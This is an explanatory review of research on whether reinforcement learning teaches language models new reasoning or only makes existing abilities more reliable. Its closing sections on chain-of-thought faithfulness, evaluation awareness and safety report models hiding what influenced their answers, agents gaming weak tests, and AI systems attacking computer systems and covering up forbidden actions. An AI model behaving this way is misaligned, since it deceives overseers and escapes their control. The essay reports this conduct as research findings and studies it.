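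*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included four of ProRL's developers, compared the two models question by question. The team sampled up to 16,384 answers per question and counted the questions that only one model ever solved.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B v2, mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 |
| ProRL 1.5B v2, other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 |
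| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, since a model may solve a very hard question once in 8,000 tries and miss it in the next 8,000. But chance alone would not make losses outnumber gains in every model tested. ProRL also had room to improve, because its starting model had failed on 841 of the questions.

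Results on individual tasks are more mixed than the totals. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's first version raised accuracy on one try from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model solved every puzzle when given 2,048 tries. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% on one try and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 tries it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, it still solved more than the base model at the largest number of tries. ProRL's claim therefore holds for some tasks, but longer training did not prevent the overall loss of coverage.

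ProRL started from a model that had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning, rather than from a base model, and that may matter. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. Reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, but when they first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions, it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32.

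Bansal and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning causes the loss of variety. But many of the models in Yue and colleagues' study had also skipped fine-tuning, and they still fell behind their base models. The most likely reason for the conflict is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while base models often need hundreds to catch up. The same limit applies to *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to search for information. The trained agent's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in sixteen. This is a large gain in reliability, but the result at 1,000 attempts is unknown.

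### Picking the right answer

A high pass@k is of little use without a way to pick out the correct sample. Tests can do this for programs and Lean can do it for proofs, but most questions have no such check. A majority vote doesn't help when only 2% of the answers are correct, unless the wrong answers are very scattered.

For most purposes, turning a rare success into a dependable one is an improvement, regardless of how the model does with 1,000 tries. Yue and colleagues accept this, and use pass@k to measure a model's potential rather than its usefulness. By their measure, training also leaves much of that potential unused. After 150 training steps, their model solved 25% of the competition problems on one try, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 tries.

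### Power sampling from an untrained model

If training mainly makes good answers more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduces such a method, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and samples in proportion to the result. With α at 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

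Developers usually make a model less random by applying the same power to one token at a time, which has a different effect. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with a probability of 20% each. When the power is applied token by token, the openings are weighted 0.4⁴ to 0.6⁴, so the program picks the first 16% of the time. When it is applied to whole answers, the weights are 0.4⁴ to 3 × 0.2⁴, and the program picks the first opening 84% of the time. Power sampling therefore accounts for where an opening leads, much as tree search is meant to.

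A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result in steps:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random earlier point, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old and new versions using the model's own probabilities. It keeps the new version if it scores better, and sometimes even if it scores worse, so that the process doesn't get stuck.
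4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block.

This procedure does not check whether an answer is correct. The table compares it with GRPO training on MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Method | MATH | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Less random tokens | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
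| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

With the Qwen model, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH and beat it on HumanEval, a task GRPO had not trained the model for. About three-quarters of the gain on MATH came from lowering the sampling temperature, and the rewriting added six points. The win with Phi is weaker evidence, because GRPO barely improved that model on MATH. Power sampling also kept its answers varied, so its pass@k did not fall below the base model's.

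Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as a single answer, and it does so for every question, while training is done once. Karan and Du's main comparison leaves out a majority vote over nine ordinary answers, which would use about as many tokens as power sampling. The follow-up *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

This method is a return to hand-designed test-time compute. Engineers choose the power, the block size and the number of rewrites, as they once chose the branches in Tree of Thoughts. Unlike Tree of Thoughts, it has no prompt for grading steps and no definition of a step. It matched a modest training run, with answers of about 700 tokens, whereas R1-Zero's training and answers were both far longer.

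### Small models with known training data

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data Qwen and Llama were pretrained on, so it is hard to say what counts as new for them. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on generated word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

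Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. Training on problems the model had already mastered, or on ones with 17 to 20 operations, did not produce the same gains.

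Prior exposure to a problem's setting also mattered. Zhang and colleagues presented the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when at most 0.1% of the pretraining data used the new setting, but succeeded with 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. With the same total computation, adding a mid-training stage on problems near the limit of the model's ability beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

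These results could reconcile the earlier studies. Pretraining data probably contain a lot of school and competition mathematics, so reinforcement learning has little to add on standard tests. ProRL's gains came mostly from other kinds of tasks, as one would expect from this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues advise training on problems that a model fails on one try but solves at least once in many tries. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) already evaluates base models by pass@k with many samples on hard problems, because a base model's single answers vary widely and often contain formatting errors.

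### Combining known skills

A model could also gain ability by combining skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual functions without showing it how to apply one to the result of another, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them. This skill carried over to a second task on which the model had practised only the separate parts. They report that ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

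Other studies found that knowing the separate skills is not enough for a model to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models that had already seen two-part problems to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had seen only the separate parts did not improve at all. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising skills separately did not reliably help with tasks that combine them.

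An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) may explain the disagreement. Qu taught small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu then gave some of the models worked examples of the operations combined, before applying GRPO to all the models.

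| Model | Examples of combinations | Pass@1, before and after GRPO | Pass@64, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | none | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 50.0% |

Without examples, Qwen never solved a combination and so never earned a reward. Qu found that Gemma, which had also seemed never to succeed, had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning. Yuan and colleagues' larger model may also have had rare successes to learn from. In the middle rows of the table, GRPO raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so training there did more than make common successes more common.

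In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown, a variant of the Game of 24, could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, and expressions of unfamiliar shapes. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)).

Theory suggests that training needs some existing ability to build on. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a method that uses only final rewards may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model. Practical problems are often easier than the worst case, especially when a model can learn simpler ones first.

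### Shortcuts that the starting model almost never finds

The best evidence that training adds ability is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They trained a small transformer on a game in which a player shrinks a string of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing ae with c or bc with a. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The reward required the right format and final letter, but did not depend on whether each replacement was allowed.

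Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels with 1,024 tries at each problem. Afterwards it solved problems at those levels within 16 tries, although it had trained only on easier ones. It had learned to merge rules, for example by replacing bae directly with a. These merged steps did not appear in pretraining but became more common than single steps about 12,500 iterations into training.

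Training the model to imitate its own successful answers improved it faster at first, but the gains soon levelled off. A successful answer may contain invalid steps, and the model learns to imitate those too. GRPO also uses failed answers, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. After brief training in removing one gate at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 tries. It also used a shortcut that training had never shown or required, reducing "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

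In both cases, the models gained a shorter method. The problems were hard only because of the length limit, and the starting models might have solved many of them with a higher limit. Still, a method that a model almost never produced before training and used regularly afterwards is new by any ordinary standard.

The distinction between ability and reliability also blurs as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices and the model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. The whole solution succeeds about six times in a million, so 1,024 tries would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises each choice to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time. Training has only made each choice more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't have solved before in any practical number of tries.

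### What the open problems of 2026 add

In 2026, trained models solved mathematical problems that had been open for years, which shows that they can go beyond answers people already knew. These results don't show which stage of training supplied the ability. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how they trained the models, and pretraining on human mathematics could have contributed a lot.

A version of Yue and colleagues' test could help settle this. The companies could sample the corresponding base models many times on the same problems and check each proof with Lean, which would rule out answers that were correct by luck. If the base models failed, the result would still be hard to interpret, because a long proof that depends on hundreds of choices might not appear in any practical number of samples, even if the base model could make each choice some of the time.

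## What is known about the changes inside the model

Counting the problems a model can solve doesn't show how it solves them. With a hand-built method, much of this can be read from the code. The Tree of Thoughts program, for example, keeps the five positions that GPT-4 rates highest and never returns to the rest, although the code doesn't show how GPT-4 arrives at its ratings. With a reasoning model, engineers choose the reward and measure the score, but any procedure the model learned is in billions of weights that nobody can read as instructions.

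Researchers therefore have to experiment by changing the training, or interfering with the model while it runs, to see how its answers change. Several results are hard to reconcile with the simple idea that the model learns from the reward which reasoning is correct.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only what earned a reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on 500 MATH problems.

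| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin flip is the strangest case, because the reward had nothing to do with the answer. GRPO scores answers relative to each other, so if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, most of the penalised ones are too. The number of correct answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why the coin flip works.

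When Llama and OLMo-2 models were trained in the same way with random or wrong rewards, their performance mostly stayed the same or got worse. The explanation must therefore involve something specific to Qwen.

Shao and colleagues identified the model's habit of writing Python as one possible reason it improved when trained on random or wrong rewards. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run programs. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Over half of the model's average gain came from problems on which it switched from words to code.

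A prompt had a similar effect. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers withheld the reward from answers containing Python, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH score. With correct rewards, code became more common at first and then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that the model learned something more from those rewards.

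### The dispute over clipping

A random reward should make any behaviour more likely as often as it makes it less likely. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping upsets this balance. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72% in one round, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Rare choices reach their limit sooner, so the increases and decreases no longer cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to do, which for this model was writing code.

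Without the clip, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how large the clip's bias could be and concluded that it was too small to teach the model anything useful. They found that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but that this alone doesn't make them more accurate. Random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models in their experiments. In their account, a strong model produces few wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. This explains why random rewards would do a strong model little harm better than it explains why they would help.

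### Memorised problems and a bad prompt

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a rival explanation, arguing that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained widely used benchmarks. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the 500 MATH problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. If a model has memorised a problem, almost any training that makes it more consistent could help it recall the answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

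Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The starting score is another problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves for free. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant one raised its MATH score by 19.4 points. Different ways of getting a better score from this model end up remarkably close together:

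| Method | Approximate MATH score |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 49% |
| Irrelevant prompt | 69% |
| Question alone, as Liu and colleagues tested it | 69% |
| Training on random rewards | 71% |
| Training on correct rewards | 79% |

The teams used different test set-ups, so gaps of a point or two mean little. But random rewards may have done little more than make up for a bad prompt. Correct rewards added about ten points beyond that.

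### Random rewards for OLMo-2

A more recent paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that random rewards can improve a model's scores even when neither memorised tests nor Qwen's prompt can explain the gain. The researchers generated new arithmetic problems and trained copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its development. An early copy barely improved even with correct rewards. A copy from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. For a copy saved after a little mid-training, random rewards raised the average score by 26.8 points, from 13.5%, and four of eight runs reached at least 59%.

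Random rewards had erratic effects on twelve copies of the model from mid-training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than ten. Random rewards are therefore a poor way to train a model, but they can show what it is capable of.

Mao and colleagues also tested the idea that strong models benefit because they write better answers. They trained the last pretraining copy and the first mid-training copy on the same answers, with the same random rewards. When the mid-training copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining copy gained 2.9. The difference must come from the copy being trained, since everything else was identical.

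In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, the model must have drawn on something it already had. They accept that this could be as superficial as a more reliable way of writing out answers.

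### Training on one problem

Correct rewards can also work with almost no data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang et al., 2025) describes training on a single problem. This is possible because the model writes new answers to the problem each round, and GRPO needs only a mix of right and wrong answers.

In Shao and colleagues' tests, training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH score by 26.0 points, three fewer than training on a full set. The trained model scored about 75%, some six points above the untrained model when prompted with only the question. With few exceptions, the method did not help models outside the Qwen family.

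*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single, carefully selected mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one. The mathematics problem contained no chemistry, so the knowledge of chemistry must already have been in the model. Training presumably changed how the model approaches questions in general, but the scores don't show what that change was.

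### A few tokens and a few weights

Other researchers have looked for where in a model's text the change appears. After "404 + 405 =", a model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, but at the start of a new sentence it may spread the probability over many. In 2025 Shenzhi Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the 20% of tokens where the probability was most spread out. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and one with 32 billion did better.

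Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much the trained model's token choices matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then ran the base and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's. They differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer.

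| What wrote the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The main finding is how rarely the models disagree. The high recovery is less surprising, because this procedure would reproduce the trained model's answer exactly if both models always wrote their top choice. But the 4% figure understates how much the answers changed, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

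About three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording. Others were more obviously useful. In one, the trained model put "Wait" after the total 404 + 405 = 809, and the answer went on to check for double counting. But when a fixed rule forced the base model to write "Wait", its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The word helps only in the right place, and none of the rules Zhang and colleagues tried reliably put it there.

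In the same experiment, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 tries, while the trained model solved 61.4%. This suggests that the trained model's better choices can be used without losing as much variety as the pass@k tests revealed.

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. Rounding may explain some of this, since computers store each parameter with few digits and a very small update can leave it unchanged. The changed parameters were spread across nearly all of the model's layers, so the finding does not locate a reasoning module.

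### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the effect of training from parts that people can interpret. They worked with a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading one token and writing the next. Adding a suitable list of numbers to the activations, called a steering vector, can push a model towards a particular behaviour. Their method has three steps:

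1. A small network called a sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind, the researchers train a steering vector that makes the base model behave that way.
3. The base model then writes an answer. Whenever the reasoning model would choose a different token, the program reads from the reasoning model's activations which kind of step is due and adds the matching vector to the base model.

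They tested nine pairs of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, four by imitating R1, and one, QwQ-32B, by both. The table gives some of the scores on the 500 MATH problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
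| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Across three sets of problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. For the reinforcement learning models, it affected only 5% to 12% of the tokens. The choice of vector mattered. Picking a kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and vectors pointing in random directions made the base model worse.

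Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The evidence about reinforcement learning is strongest for small models and easy problems. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, steering closed only about 50% to 60% of the gap on the two sets of MATH problems, so much of what these models learned remains unexplained. The evidence about imitation is weaker still, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what the imitation-trained models learned.

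The steered base model needs the reasoning model throughout to determine when a step is due, and Zhang and colleagues' mixture depends on its trained model in the same way. Both experiments suggest that good timing accounts for much of the gain, but neither shows how the trained model determines that timing.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

An erasure experiment by He and colleagues showed that reasoning models use the chain of thought they write out. But this text can still omit something that determined the answer, so it is not necessarily a complete explanation of how the model reached it.

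Anthropic researchers tested in 2025 whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The other chains contained an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so these rates may not apply to long calculations that it can do only by writing out the steps.

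*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, their written reasoning may therefore become a less complete record of how they reach their answers.

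### Reading the activations

The alternative is to examine the activations directly. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

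*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns a list of activations into a paragraph of English and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the paragraph. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the paragraphs for 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems indicated that Claude took the task to be an evaluation, although it didn't say so. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

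A written description of a model's activations can be good enough to reconstruct them and still contain mistakes, so such descriptions need checking against what the model does. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that read activations.

Researchers use another tool, the Jacobian lens, to look for concepts a model uses on the way to an answer. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima might represent Peru without writing it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds such concepts more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary. Finding a concept also does not by itself show how the model uses it.

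### Why this matters for safety

Different procedures can pass the same test, so predicting what a model will do in untested situations requires knowing which procedure it learned. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to repair the program or to satisfy the tests by any means available. The two procedures look alike when the tests are thorough, but they lead to different behaviour when a test is weak and nobody is checking.

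A readable program has faults too, but engineers can trace what it will do when, for instance, every branch of a search fails. With a trained model, they have to create the situation and see what the model does, and they can't create every situation in advance. If the model can tell it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

A model's written reasoning may not explain why it acted as it did, which is already a practical problem for people investigating AI misbehavior. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

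### Open questions and experiments that could help

- **Why do random rewards sometimes help?** The studies used different models, prompts and problems. A decisive test would train a model whose pretraining data is public, with and without the clip, over many random seeds. It would use newly generated problems and compare the results with the best prompt for the untrained model.
- **What does a single training problem change?** Researchers could apply Zhang and colleagues' token comparison to a model trained on one problem and a model trained on thousands. If both depart from the base model at the same places and in the same way, the extra problems mostly reinforce the same change.
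- **How does a trained model time its steps?** In Venhoff and colleagues' set-up, a classifier that reads only the base model's activations could replace the reasoning model. If steering still worked, the base model would already contain the signal for when to check or change course. If it failed, training probably created that signal, or the classifier was too simple to find it.
- **Do the altered weights contain separable habits?** Restoring the original values one group at a time would show whether checking, backtracking and accuracy disappear separately or together.
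- **Are the English descriptions of activations true?** Researchers could train a model to use a known but unspoken rule, see whether the description reveals it, and then alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts.
- **Do any of these findings hold for the strongest models?** The token and steering experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly school or competition mathematics. Repeating them on leading models requires both the base and the trained weights, which for most of those models only the developers have.
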